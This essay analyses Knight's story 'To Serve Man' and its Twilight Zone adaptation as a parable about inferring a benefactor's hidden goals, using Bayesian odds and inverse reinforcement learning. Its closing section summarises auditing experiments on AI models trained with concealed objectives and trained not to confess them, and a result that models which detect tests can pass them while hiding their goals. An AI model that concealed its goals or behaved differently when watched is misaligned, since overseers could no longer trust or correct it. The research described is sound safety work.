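# "To Serve Man": Damon Knight's story as a parable about misjudging a seemingly kind alien

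## Damon Knight's 1950 story

"To Serve Man" is a short story by the American science fiction writer Damon Knight (1922–2002), first published in the November 1950 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction*. Rod Serling adapted it for the television series *The Twilight Zone* in 1962. In the story, ugly aliens come to Earth, end hunger and war, and ask for nothing in return. Then a human translator discovers that one of their books, *How to Serve Man*, is a cookbook. People still cite the story mostly as a warning. The entry on it in Fancyclopedia, an encyclopedia written by science fiction fans, gives the moral as "Beware of aliens bearing gifts" and describes the title as fans' shorthand for all such stories.

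### The plot

Peter, the narrator, is a translator at the United Nations. The aliens are the Kanamits, though Knight writes "Kanamit" for the group and "Kanama" for one of them. In the text in *Short Stories Vol 1*, a later collection of Knight's work, Peter says they look "something like pigs and something like people." They are short, plump and bristly, with snouts and three-fingered hands. Three of them sit through a plenary session in green shorts and leather harness, politely watching each speaker.

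The Kanamits have already demonstrated a cheap source of power, but many delegates want a closer look before committing to anything. At the previous session, the Soviet delegate asked what motive the Kanamits could have for offering such gifts "while asking nothing in return". One of them now answers, and a lie detector registers no falsehood. Their mission is "to bring to you the peace and plenty which we ourselves enjoy", as they have done for other races across the galaxy. An Earth without hunger, war or needless suffering "will be our reward". The Ukrainian delegate jumps up to speak, but time has run out and the Secretary-General closes the session.

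The next day government laboratories around the world report on the power source. The little metal boxes give more electricity than a nuclear reactor, run almost forever, and cost so little that everybody on Earth could own one. By early afternoon seventeen countries are setting up factories to make them. A day later the Kanamits bring a device that raises the fertility of any arable land by 60 to 100 per cent. The day after that they bring a box on a tripod, which generates a field in which no explosive can detonate. The Kanamit who presents it ignores a sharp question from the Secretary-General, holds up the plans on a worldwide broadcast, and asks viewers to photograph their screens. "If one nation has it, all must have it," he explains. The field also stops petrol and diesel engines, so no country can equip a modern army.

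Peter expects the United Nations to run out of disputes, so after a few months he leaves for a translator's job at the Kanamit embassy. There he meets his old colleague Grigori, who distrusted the aliens from the start and has joined the staff to find out what they want. Grigori had hoped to travel with one of the ten-year "exchange groups" that take humans to the Kanamits' home planet, but the quota filled within a week, so he studies their language instead. He steals a book, and Peter, feeling slightly guilty, helps him decipher its ideographs using embassy notices and a very limited dictionary.

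Peter and Grigori take a few weeks to translate the title, *How to Serve Man*. Peter assumes the book is a handbook for new Kanamit embassy staff. A shipload of them arrives about once a month, and the Kanamits are opening clinics and research laboratories. In less than a year, armies, shortages and unemployment have disappeared. The Kanamits are nearly ready to announce ways of making humans taller, stronger and healthier, and they have a potential cure for heart disease and cancer. When Peter returns from a holiday in Canada, Grigori looks dreadful. The Kanamits have put both men on the passenger list for the next exchange ship, and Grigori has read the first paragraph of the book. He tells Peter, "It's a cookbook," and the story ends.

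### Peter's trust and Grigori's question

Peter has a better case for trusting the Kanamits than Grigori admits when he calls him a fool, though most readers probably agree with Grigori by the last line. The gifts are free and they work, and human scientists in government laboratories confirmed that the first one did. The Kanamits released the plans for the explosion suppressor in a way that kept any government from hoarding it. Peter is right that Earth is a paradise compared with what it was. He also starts to cite a human precedent for strangers who travel a long way to do good without profit, but Grigori cuts him off after "Why do missionaries".

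Peter's best evidence that the Kanamits are sincere is their book. A speech at the United Nations might be propaganda, but they didn't leave the book lying around for humans to find. "They mean it," he tells Grigori. His reasoning is sound, since people are usually more candid when writing for their own side than when addressing strangers, but he has read only the book's title.

Grigori's first reason for distrusting the Kanamits is much worse. He complains that nobody can trust a thing that "looks as if it ate the baby", which is prejudice, even if the line is a good joke on a second reading. By the time he meets Peter at the embassy, he has recognized the prejudice. He says he still hates the Kanamits by instinct but can discount the feeling, and he even grants that "they mean us nothing but good". He still wants an answer to the Soviet delegate's question. The Kanamits said what they wanted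 to do but never why, and calling human peace and plenty their reward doesn't explain why they want it.

Grigori also rejects the comparison with missionaries, because missionaries have a religious motive and the Kanamits have never mentioned a religion. They also sent a diplomatic delegation, which acts for a whole people. Grigori doesn't go this far, but a government that gives everything away on planet after planet, unlike a saint who does so, presumably has a policy, and somebody at home must think it worthwhile. He expects the reason to be obscure and to belong "to their psychology and not to ours", so he looks for it in the language the Kanamits use among themselves.

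The Soviet delegate asks why the aliens want to improve Earth before the story opens, and Grigori never stops asking. *To Serve Man by Damon Knight*, Auditory Anthology's notes to an audio reading of the story, is therefore not quite right to call this "the question nobody thought to ask". But it explains well that everyone else drops the question because the first answer was so reassuring that a second question felt ungrateful.

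Grigori goes wrong in the general law he offers as support, that "there is no such thing as a completely disinterested altruism." If the law means that helpers always seek material profit, it is refuted by people who give blood, send money anonymously or jump into rivers after strangers. A defender can reply that these people gain a clear conscience, but then anything counts as a gain, and the law no longer distinguishes aliens who would enjoy seeing a world without hunger from aliens who want to eat humans.

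It is also possible to gain from people without harming them. A doctor takes a fee, and a merchant wants customers who can afford to buy. Grigori seems to know this, since in the embassy lounge he believes both that the Kanamits have something to gain and that they wish humans well. He changes his mind after reading one paragraph of a stolen book. His suspicion is right and his question is a good one, but the premise that the Kanamits stand to gain contributes very little to his discovery, except perhaps by making him stubborn enough to keep working through a bad dictionary.

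### The pun on "serve"

In *To serve man*, the linguist Arnold Zwicky (2020) lays out the relevant senses of "serve" from the *New Oxford American Dictionary*. The verb can mean to perform duties or services for someone, as a man may serve his church, or to present food or drink, as a host serves wine. The joke depends on both senses taking a direct object, which is the beneficiary in the first sense and can be the food in the second. Because "serve man" has the same grammar either way, the phrase doesn't show whether "man" is the beneficiary or the food.

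Peter and Grigori translate the words of the title correctly but misunderstand what they mean. The phrase has two readings, and only context can show which is intended. They work in an embassy full of new staff, and new clinics are opening every month, so they naturally guess that the book is a staff handbook. Peter then takes the title as evidence that the Kanamits' good works are sincere, even though those good works led them to read the title that way. They can only escape this circular reasoning by translating more of the book.

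The commentator at Auditory Anthology argues that both readings are true at once, since everything the Kanamits do is consistent with either. Zwicky explains that the Kanamits treat humans as farming societies have treated cattle, pigs and sheep, nurturing them to get the most food value and then slaughtering them.

### Final and instrumental goals

Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help it reach a final goal. If Grigori has understood the book, the Kanamits' final goal is to eat people, and keeping humanity well fed, healthy and at peace is an instrumental one.

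The help is real. The soil device produces more grain, which feeds hungry families but also fattens them for slaughter. Peace keeps people from killing one another and also leaves them without weapons. A farmer who pays a vet to treat a sick calf sincerely wants it to recover, and could say so to any lie detector, but the farmer's care lasts only as long as it serves the farmer. The Kanamit likewise want people to thrive so that they can eat them, whereas someone who valued human welfare for its own sake would be content just to see people thrive.

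Knight leaves the Kanamits' motive for the reader to infer. Grigori has read only one paragraph of their cookbook, and the story never shows a Kanamit eating a human. The cookbook is good evidence that Kanamits eat humans. It doesn't establish that they ended war and hunger for that purpose, though almost every reader will infer it. The distinction between pursuing a goal for its own sake and pursuing it as a means to another also matters in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend.

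### Reprints, a late award and the critics

Everett F. Bleiler and T. E. Dikty chose the story for *The Best Science-Fiction Stories: 1951* and again for *Frontiers in Space* in 1955, according to Author Wars' *To Serve Man*, a bibliographic listing. Knight included it in his own collection *Far Out* in 1961, and it reappeared in *The Best of Damon Knight* in 1976. SF Encyclopedia's *Knight, Damon* calls it famous and places it among the "urbane and darkly humorous" stories for which *Galaxy* gave him a market. Variety SF's *Galaxy Science Fiction, Vol 1 No 2* (2010), a blog post, describes it as one of the most imitated stories of flash-fiction length, about a page.

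"To Serve Man" won the 1951 Retro Hugo for Best Short Story half a century after it was published. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugo Awards each year, but the 1951 convention gave none, and later conventions may fill such gaps with "Retro Hugos". According to the Hugo Awards' *1951 Retro-Hugo Awards*, the official record, the Millennium Philcon convention presented the 1951 awards on 31 August 2001, after a final vote of 886 ballots. The other finalists in Fancyclopedia's *1951 Best Short Story Retro Hugo* were Fritz Leiber's "Coming Attraction", from the same issue of *Galaxy*, Richard Matheson's "Born of Man and Woman", A. J. Deutsch's "A Subway Named Mobius" and Reginald Bretnor's "The Gnurrs Come from the Voodvork Out".

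Many reviewers think the Retro Hugo voters chose the wrong story. Rich Horton (2022) cites the win as an example of a general problem with Retro Hugos, that people vote for what they remember. The blogger at Dreaming About Other Worlds (2001) wonders whether voters remembered the story or only the television episode. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review* (2023) gives the story 3.5 out of 5, calls the twist effective but the whole less incisive than Knight's best work, and favors Leiber for the award. A reader commented there that the story had really won for "Best Twilight Zone Adaptation Source". The suggestion that the episode swayed voters is plausible but hard to prove, because ballots don't record voters' reasons.

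Opinions of the story depend on how much a reader likes a punch line. The reviewer in SF Magazines' *Galaxy v01n02, November 1950* considers it half a dozen pages of set-up for a joke, "and not a very good one at that", but acknowledges that other people evidently find it witty. Matthew Wuertz, in Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, November 1950*, likes that Knight ends the story as soon as he delivers the punch line.

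The most specific complaint is about the pun. *To Serve Man by Damon Knight* (Philosophical Asides, 2013), whose reviewer guessed the ending from the title, objects that the "catastrophic pun" works only if a Kanamit idiom matches an English one exactly. Knight seems to have noticed the problem, because he has Grigori remark early on that some Kanamit idioms are "quite similar to English". The reviewer thinks this makes the problem worse, because Grigori has just raised the interesting idea that a language reflects its speakers' basic assumptions, and Knight uses it for a play on words. A reader who commented on Zwicky's post also found it very unlikely that an alien word would share the ambiguity of "serve".

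The plot doesn't need the Kanamit title to be a pun, though the objection is fair if it is one. Suppose the Kanamit word means only "dish up". A small staff dictionary might well translate it correctly as "serve", and two men who think well of their employers would then take "serve" to mean "help". The ambiguity would exist only in English. Grigori's line about idioms suggests that Knight had the less likely version in mind, in which the Kanamit title is also a pun. In the likelier version, the Kanamits intended no pun and the translators made an ordinary mistake.

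## The 1962 Twilight Zone episode

Rod Serling, who created *The Twilight Zone*, adapted "To Serve Man" for the show's third season, and CBS broadcast the episode on 2 March 1962. He kept the free gifts, the lie detector and the cookbook. Auditory Anthology's claim that Knight "handed Serling a completed machine" is fair to the plot, but the humans in Serling's version make a different mistake, because he changed who discovers the truth, how late they discover it and why nobody discovered it sooner.

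### Taller aliens and a forgotten book

Serling's episode makes the Kanamits bald giants a little over nine feet tall, whereas in Knight's story they look like short, hairy pigs. The Twilight Zone Vortex (2017), a blog that reviews the series episode by episode, credits the design to the make-up artist William Tuttle. He gave Richard Kiel, an actor more than seven feet tall, a swollen head to suggest a large brain. Kiel also wore a long silver robe and platform shoes.

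The aliens' ugliness had a purpose in the story. Science Fiction Ruminations quotes Peter's admission that when something with "the countenance of a fiend" offers a gift, "you are disinclined to accept". Philosophical Asides suggests that Knight wanted readers to feel guilty about distrusting the aliens. A fair-minded person has to discount the disgust, but can easily discount some good reasons for suspicion along with it.

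Serling's humans have no such prejudice to overcome, because his Kanamits look wise. In the episode's subtitles on Amara, a captioning site, the codebreaker Michael Chambers guesses that they are "probably 500 times as intelligent as we are". He later remembers people looking for "father images". Serling's humans trust the Kanamits partly out of deference, whereas Peter was trying to be fair. Serling also drops Knight's joke about pigs who farm people, though Chambers still compares humans to "frightened farm animals".

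In the story, Grigori steals the book. In the television episode, a Kanamit leaves it behind at the United Nations, and nobody asks whether he meant to. Someone in the code room observes that he hasn't mentioned the loss and is "probably unconcerned". This change undoes Peter's best argument for trusting the Kanamits, because a book they left behind could be a plant. The episode also shortens the title from *How to Serve Man* to *To Serve Man*, which sounds more like a motto than a manual. The book turns out to be genuine, so presumably the Kanamit was careless, didn't think humans could read it, or didn't mind if they did.

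The translation is harder to believe than in the story, because Chambers has no dictionary. He lists methods his staff have tried, such as "single transposition, double transposition", but these unscramble messages in a language the codebreaker already knows, so they would not turn Kanamit into English. Great Books Guy, a blog, reports that the *Twilight Zone* historian Marc Scott Zicree criticized both the translation and the pun.

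### The lie-detector test

When a Kanamit first addresses the United Nations, the Soviet delegate, whom Serling names Gregori, asks whether the aliens have an ulterior motive. The Kanamit replies, "There is nothing ulterior in our motives. Nothing at all." Several delegates ask for tests. The Kanamits agree, and a week later the delegates watch a film of the results.

The film shows a Kanamit connected to three instruments that record his heartbeat, his brain waves, and the electrical conductivity of his palm, which changes with sweat. Nobody knows how a Kanamit's body works, so the scientist in charge first checks whether it reacts to lying as a human body does. He asks each question twice, and the Kanamit gives one true answer and one false one. Asked which of two objects is longer, he says "The gray" and then "The black". Asked how he got to Earth, he says "Walked" and then "In a spaceship".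 The scientist says that after many such trials, he and his colleagues are satisfied that the instruments work.

He then asks the delegates' question about the Kanamits' motive "in offering such great gifts". The Kanamit answers that their mission is simply to bring Earth peace and plenty, and that an end to hunger, war and needless suffering "will be our reward". Chambers recalls that the machine "showed no deviation".

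Knight's story has the same test, and Serling took the answer from it almost word for word. As The Twilight Zone Vortex points out, both versions rely on the convenient idea that Kanamits respond to a lie detector exactly as people do.

Even a perfect lie detector only shows whether a speaker believes his words. Auditory Anthology says it tests "the statement, not the omission". The Kanamits really do intend to end hunger and war, and they go on to do it. But when the scientist asked about their final goal, the Kanamit named an instrumental one. His listeners assumed there was nothing more, because a human who says that your happiness is his reward usually means that he wants nothing else from you. Philosophical Asides quotes a remark by Knight's Grigori that applies here: "They told the truth, though, as far as that went."

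The word "simply" is harder to excuse because it implies that there is nothing more to tell. Serling's Kanamit also tells at least one plain lie. At the United Nations, with no instruments attached, he says "nothing ulterior", which is false if his people came for meat. When the Kanamit is later connected to the instruments, the scientist asks him an open question instead of repeating Gregori's yes-or-no one, so he can choose which true things to say.

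The Twilight Zone Vortex calls the lie-detector scene ludicrous and unnecessary. The plot would probably work without it, but public suspicion ends with the test. In the next scenes, deserts turn into gardens and armies disband.

### Chambers stops and Patty carries on

In Knight's story, Peter and Grigori work on their stolen book in secret, while in the episode Chambers has the support of the United States government. The White House wants to know what the Kanamits are up to, a dozen people work on the text overnight, and a colonel tells Chambers to continue until he can report "precisely" what it says. They get as far as the title, which one of the men calls "reasonably altruistic".

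Chambers never finishes the job. Some time later he and his assistant Patty sit in an office with nothing to do, since world peace has ended the need for secret messages. He tells her he "gave up trying a month ago". At the start, he had said that if the Kanamits were as helpful as he thought, the colonels would be out of work and he probably would be too.

The episode changes the lesson most by having Chambers lose interest in the book. In Knight's story, Peter trusts the Kanamits but still helps to translate it. In the episode, the Kanamits make life so pleasant that Chambers, whose job is to check on them, no longer sees the point, and his superiors apparently stop asking for the result. The Kanamits don't hide the book or forbid anyone to read it.

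Patty keeps working on the book. When she first saw the title, she said that she wanted to believe it but didn't know what to think. By now she has signed up for a trip to the Kanamits' planet, and working on the book is "the next best thing" while she waits for a place. Unlike Grigori, who solves the puzzle because he is suspicious, Patty solves it because she is curious and has time on her hands, which suggests that people don't need to be cynics to keep checking. But an urgent government project has become one assistant's hobby, so the work takes a long time.

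### The scale, the ramp and the cell

The Kanamits weigh the passengers as they board, but nobody in the queue remarks on it. They chat about the planet's mean temperature of 76 degrees, its clothes like spun gold and its baseball leagues. One woman knows about the shopping tour because her sister has written to her from there. Serling never explains whether such letters are forged or new arrivals have a pleasant first few days. The scale could also have an innocent explanation, since a ship's crew might want to know its load. Its purpose becomes obvious only in the last scene, when a Kanamit tells the captive Chambers, "We wouldn't want you to lose weight," and urges him to eat.

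Knight's two translators learn the truth while they are still on Earth and have a little time, though it isn't clear what they could do with it. In Serling's version, Chambers learns it only as he boards the ship, when Patty runs up and shouts her warning, and a Kanamit forces him inside. At the first session a Kanamit had promised, "We will not force anything on you." The Kanamits don't need to use force until Chambers tries to turn back, because people have been queuing to leave.

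Viewers can use the loudspeaker announcements to estimate how many people leave Earth during Patty's delay. An early departure is flight 267, and Chambers's is flight 914. If the flights are numbered in order and each ship takes a few thousand people, as Chambers says, two or three million have left before anyone on Earth reads past the title.

Viewers know from the opening scene that something has gone wrong, because Chambers is already a prisoner on the ship, refusing meals and telling the story in flashback. The Twilight Zone Vortex considers this frame to be padding. Philosophical Asides thinks it may ruin the story for some people but also makes it personal, since the narrator himself is going to be eaten.

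Knight's readers know only what Peter knows, so the Kanamits can fool them along with him. Because of the frame, Serling's viewers instead watch other people being fooled, which makes the mistake look easier to avoid than it was. Chambers adds to this impression when he says in hindsight that people were watching the clock "when we should have been checking off a calendar", though he didn't think so when he gave up on the book.

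### Columbus, soup and blame

Serling's opening narration introduces the Kanamit as "a Christopher Columbus from another galaxy and another time". Many Americans in 1962 had learned to think of Columbus as a hero, so the line might pass for a compliment on a first viewing. On a second viewing, it casts humans as the people Columbus met, for whom his arrival was a catastrophe, and puts the blame on the visitors.

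Serling's closing narration doesn't mention the Kanamits. He calls the story "the cycle of going from dust to dessert", in which man goes from "the ruler of a planet" to "an ingredient in someone's soup", and he sounds more amused than angry. Chambers keeps saying "we" when he lists what people should have done. Just before the narration, he turns to the audience and asks whether they are still on Earth or on the ship with him. According to Great Books Guy, this is the only episode in which anyone but Serling addresses viewers directly.

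Serling is harder on the humans here than they deserve, and his narration with the Columbus comparison is fairer. Within days of the landing, the humans had asked about the Kanamits' motives and assigned codebreakers to the book, and they soon tested a Kanamit as well. They were wrong to stop investigating, but they stopped because the Kanamits deceived them.

### "It's a cookbook!"

The production went badly. The Twilight Zone Vortex reports that Serling and his producer, Buck Houghton, disliked the first cut, ordered new scenes and replaced Kiel's voice with another actor's. The finished episode contains more stock footage than any other in the series. The shot of the saucer arriving over Washington comes from *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), in which people also have to guess what an alien visitor wants. The shot of the saucer leaving with Chambers comes from *Earth vs. the Flying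 Saucers* (1956), a film about an invasion. These sources suit the plot, though that may well be a coincidence.

People mostly remember the line that Susan Cummings shouts as Patty, "It's a cookbook!" Grigori says the same words in the story, but too wearily for them to have become a catchphrase. Lloyd Bochner, who had played Chambers, shouts the line himself in a cameo in *The Naked Gun 2½* (1991). An unofficial emblem of a US Air Force unit also refers to the episode.

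The parody in the first *Simpsons* Halloween special (1990) has more of an argument. Lisa finds an alien book that seems to be titled *How to Cook Humans*. Dust was hiding part of the title, which is actually *How to Cook for Forty Humans*, and the offended aliens take the family home. Lisa's suspicion is reasonable but wrong, and the family loses a paradise because of it.

Critics have mostly praised the episode. In 2013, *TV Guide* named its ending the greatest twist of all time, and in 2019 *Rolling Stone* ranked it first among the show's 25 best episodes. The Miami Herald's *1962 'The Twilight Zone' Episode Was Ranked as Having the Best Plot Twist* reports that TVLine also ranked its twist first. In *1. To Serve Man*, his excerpt from the *Rolling Stone* list, Collins hints at a political reading when he jokes that millions of Americans would surely never "blindly follow someone who's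 promised to solve their problems". The Twilight Zone Vortex gives the episode only a B because of its thin characters and rough editing.

Some of the praise for the episode gets the plot wrong. The entry in TIME's *Top 10 Twilight Zone Episodes* (2009) describes a book that "promises to solve all the world's ills", and the Miami Herald likewise describes the Kanamits using the book to tackle world hunger. In the episode, they do this with their technology. Humans can read only the book's title until Patty reaches the ramp, so retellings that credit the book make their trust look better founded than it was.

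### The Kanamits in 2020

The Kanamits returned in "You Might Also Like", which Osgood Perkins wrote and directed as the last episode of Jordan Peele's revival of the series. TV Guide lists it among the ten episodes that CBS All Access released together on 25 June 2020. Janet Warren, whose baby was stillborn, lives in a spotless suburb where everyone is waiting for a product called the Egg, which will supposedly "make everything OK again". Janet asks a neighbor why she wants one, and she answers, "Because it's coming out?"

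The Kanamits are responsible for the Egg. They have studied humans through television commercials, and they tell Janet, "we can see your wanting from space". The Egg will hatch a carnivorous monster meant to wipe out humanity. O'Brien, in *The Next Twilight Zone Reboot Should Steal A Director From The Last*, points out that this differs from the original, in which Chambers expected everyone to be eaten. The Kanamits still discuss how Janet would taste.

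The A.V. Club's *The Twilight Zone's stylish "To Serve Man" sequel cautions about consumerism* praises the wit but finds the satire too blunt and the theme barely connected to the first episode. A reader replied that the sequel tells the same story, with people buying the Egg instead of moving to the alien paradise. The reader is right that both show people lining up eagerly, but the gifts are very different. In the 1962 episode, the Kanamits gave people the food and peace they needed, and those gifts worked. The Egg does nobody any good, so the sequel drops the most puzzling part of the original, which is that the aliens really help people while meaning them harm.

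In *Director Oz Perkins' Twilight Zone Season 2 episode is a giant homage*, Perkins tells Grebey that he brought the Kanamits back out of reverence for the old series and that his subject was "one woman's broken heart". He wasn't really trying to extend the parable, but he does make an important change to it. Chambers tries to get off the ship as soon as he hears what the book is, whereas Janet goes to collect her Egg after learning exactly what it will do.

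## What the humans could have inferred

The humans in both versions could have explained the Kanamits' help by supposing that the Kanamits value human welfare (the benefactor hypothesis) or that they want to eat humans (the farmer hypothesis). Almost everything people saw in the first year fits both hypotheses.

### The likelihood ratio

How far a piece of evidence should move anyone from one hypothesis toward the other depends on how strongly each of them predicted it. Statisticians call the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis the "likelihood" of that hypothesis, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* considers unfortunate but now unavoidable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

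odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A delegate at the United Nations might start with a 10 per cent chance that the Kanamits are farmers, or odds of 1 to 9. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if farmers | Probability if benefactors | Likelihood ratio | Chance of "farmer" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts, a passed lie-detector test and a kindly title | about the same | about the same | about 1 | 10% |
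| One-way trips with weighing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | about 47% |
| Recipes in the book | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | about 99.8% |

If the odds that the aliens mean harm start at 1 to 9, the weighing raises them to 8 to 9, or 8 chances in 17. The recipes then raise them to 4,000 to 9.

The gifts are strong evidence against an invasion, because conquerors rarely give away electricity, so people who had feared invasion were right to feel relieved. But as invasion came to look unlikely, people should have grown more confident in both of the other explanations, and most people in the story seem to have done so only for the pleasant one.

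The humans might have learned much more from the lie-detector test if the scientist had instead asked the Kanamit whether his people eat humans. Suppose a benefactor would pass with probability 0.99 and a farmer with probability 0.05. A pass would then have cut the delegate's 10 per cent probability that the Kanamit were farmers to about half of one per cent, and a failure would have raised it to about 91 per cent.

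A ratio of 8 is good evidence but isn't conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives a similar case, a drug test that correctly identifies 95 per cent of heroin users and 90 per cent of non-users, for a ratio of 9.5. If 3 per cent of the population use heroin, someone who tests positive has only a 22.7 per cent chance of being a user.

The recipes would persuade almost anybody. Even a delegate who started at one chance in a thousand would end at 80 per cent. But that result depends on the tiny probability in the last row, which is tiny only if humans are the ingredient. Benefactors who feed a hungry planet might well own a book of meals for humans, as the aliens in the *Simpsons* parody do. If the delegate knows only that the book contains recipes of some sort, the probability that a benefactor would own one might be 0.05. The ratio then falls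 to 10 and her final figure to about 90 per cent.

The starting 10 per cent is the hardest number to defend. The farmer hypothesis is oddly specific, which is a reason to start lower. But humans are the only species we know that feeds and doctors other animals on a large scale, and they eat most of those animals. The example also leaves out other motives, such as wanting laborers or laboratory subjects, which would explain one-way trips about as well as farming.

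### Belief and decision

A delegate who sees a 10 per cent chance that the Kanamits are farming humans for food believes they are probably kind, but she still shouldn't board their ship. Suppose a safe trip is worth 1 to her and being eaten is worth −100. The expected value of boarding is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100, or −9.1. The trip breaks even only when the chance that they are farming humans falls to 1 in 101, just under 1 per cent.

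She does better by waiting. If she stays at home until somebody has translated the book, and boards only if it proves harmless, she has a 90 per cent chance of a trip worth 1 and almost no chance of being eaten. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.9, minus any loss from the delay. Chambers could have done the same by taking a later flight.

Accepting the food is much safer than boarding a ship, because grain from the soil device feeds people whether or not the Kanamits are farming humans. Suppose the grain is worth 10 to a hungry person, being eaten is a loss of 100, and there is a 10% chance that the Kanamits are farming humans. If they are, suppose accepting the grain adds 5 percentage points to that person's chance of being eaten. Accepting it is then worth 10 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 100, or 9.5. The explosion suppressor is riskier than the grain, since a country that has given up its army can't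 easily reverse that decision.

Too much suspicion also leads to deaths. If the Kanamits are benefactors and humans send them away, people will keep dying of hunger and war, and in Knight's story also of heart disease and cancer. Suppose the gifts would save ten million lives a year, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the Kanamits are farming humans for food. Then there is a 90 per cent chance that refusing the gifts would let ten million people a year die needlessly.

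The possible loss is larger. Earth had about 2.5 billion people in 1950, and a one-in-ten chance of losing all of them is an expected loss of 250 million, as many as the gifts would save in 25 years. But this comparison assumes that farmers would eat everyone and that a refusal would stop them. Farmers usually keep enough of the herd alive to breed, and a species that can cross the galaxy and disable every gun on Earth could probably take people without their consent. On these numbers, the humans' best policy was probably to accept the grain and electricity, postpone the trips, and keep several people working on the book.

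### Why behavior underdetermines goals

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer what an agent wants from its behavior. They represent these wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state the agent can be in, and look for a function that the behavior would maximize. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) noted that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behavior, a basic difficulty it called degeneracy.

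Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem as an inequality. Let R be the list of rewards, and let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving between states under the observed behavior π. Let P_a be the same table for an agent that takes action a, and let γ be a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The behavior is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

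(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps behaving as it has. The inequality therefore means that the agent would gain nothing by departing once from the observed behavior. A list of zeros always satisfies it, because an agent that wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another. Many nontrivial lists usually satisfy it too.

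In a small example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x rewards it, or perhaps a second square, y, gives it a smaller reward and it passes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Watching the agent in this maze can't settle which is true, so Amin and Singh move the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4.

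They prove that an experimenter who can build any environment needs few of them, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter can then recover the agent's rewards except for their scale and zero point, which don't affect behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, later proved a similar result for a standard kind of agent whose choices are partly random. Observers can recover its rewards up to a constant if they see it act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

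The humans saw the Kanamits only in conditions where benefactors and farmers would act alike. Both would feed people, cure them and stop their wars, and their behavior would differ only after the ships had left. People could have tested the Kanamits by asking for return tickets, or for human inspectors at the destination. A benefactor would have little reason to refuse, whereas a farmer would have to refuse or arrange an elaborate fake.

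They didn't need to know everything about the Kanamits' goals, either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that identifying a unique reward function is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application. A starving person could accept the Kanamits' food whether they were benefactors or farmers fattening livestock, but anyone boarding their ship needed to know which they were.

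Even an observer who knows an agent's goal can't always predict its behavior in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each works on its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it on people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different models of the disease match every past observation. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20 per cent of the new patients and the second for 80 per cent. In the other, the first succeeds for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so can't predict its choice. In other cases, the paper's theorem lets an observer rule out some actions, which could be enough to establish that the AI won't take a dangerous one.

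Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behavior into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns wants into actions. Suppose a woman takes chocolate whenever someone offers it. She may like chocolate and choose what she likes, or hate chocolate and always choose what she hates. The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, so it predicts the same behavior, and a computer program that describes it needs to be only slightly longer.

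Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. One is that the woman wants nothing and just behaves as she does. A realistic explanation has to include her particular biases, which are complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. More observations can't remove this ambiguity, even in new environments. They argue that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that humans already share such assumptions when they judge one another. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one can contrive a language that makes any chosen explanation the shortest.

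This result matters less for the Kanamits than Ng and Russell's does. It's fair to assume that a species with interstellar travel is reasonably good at getting what it wants, which rules out the possibility that the Kanamits hate feeding people and do it by mistake. The farmer hypothesis is still consistent with that assumption, because farming is a competent way to get meat.

### Two experiments on AI models

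People who test AI models face a similar difficulty. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if a model can detect signs of a test, its good behavior in the test isn't enough to identify its underlying goals. In two recent experiments, researchers therefore looked for the kind of evidence the humans in Knight's story lacked, although the researchers don't make this comparison themselves.

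Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden objective in a model and challenged four teams of people to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three teams succeeded. They built a larger version of the test, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

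The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many fragments of plain text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where a model's output may include information it withholds in conversation. Peter uses much the same reasoning when he argues that the Kanamits would be more candid in their own book than in a speech.

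Another tool adjusted the target's internal activity to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3 per cent. The models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. In other runs, the investigator had good evidence but didn't see what it meant, rather like the passengers standing on the scale.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident, and their main results come from a single base model. Results also varied greatly with the training method. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigator also knew that there was something to find.

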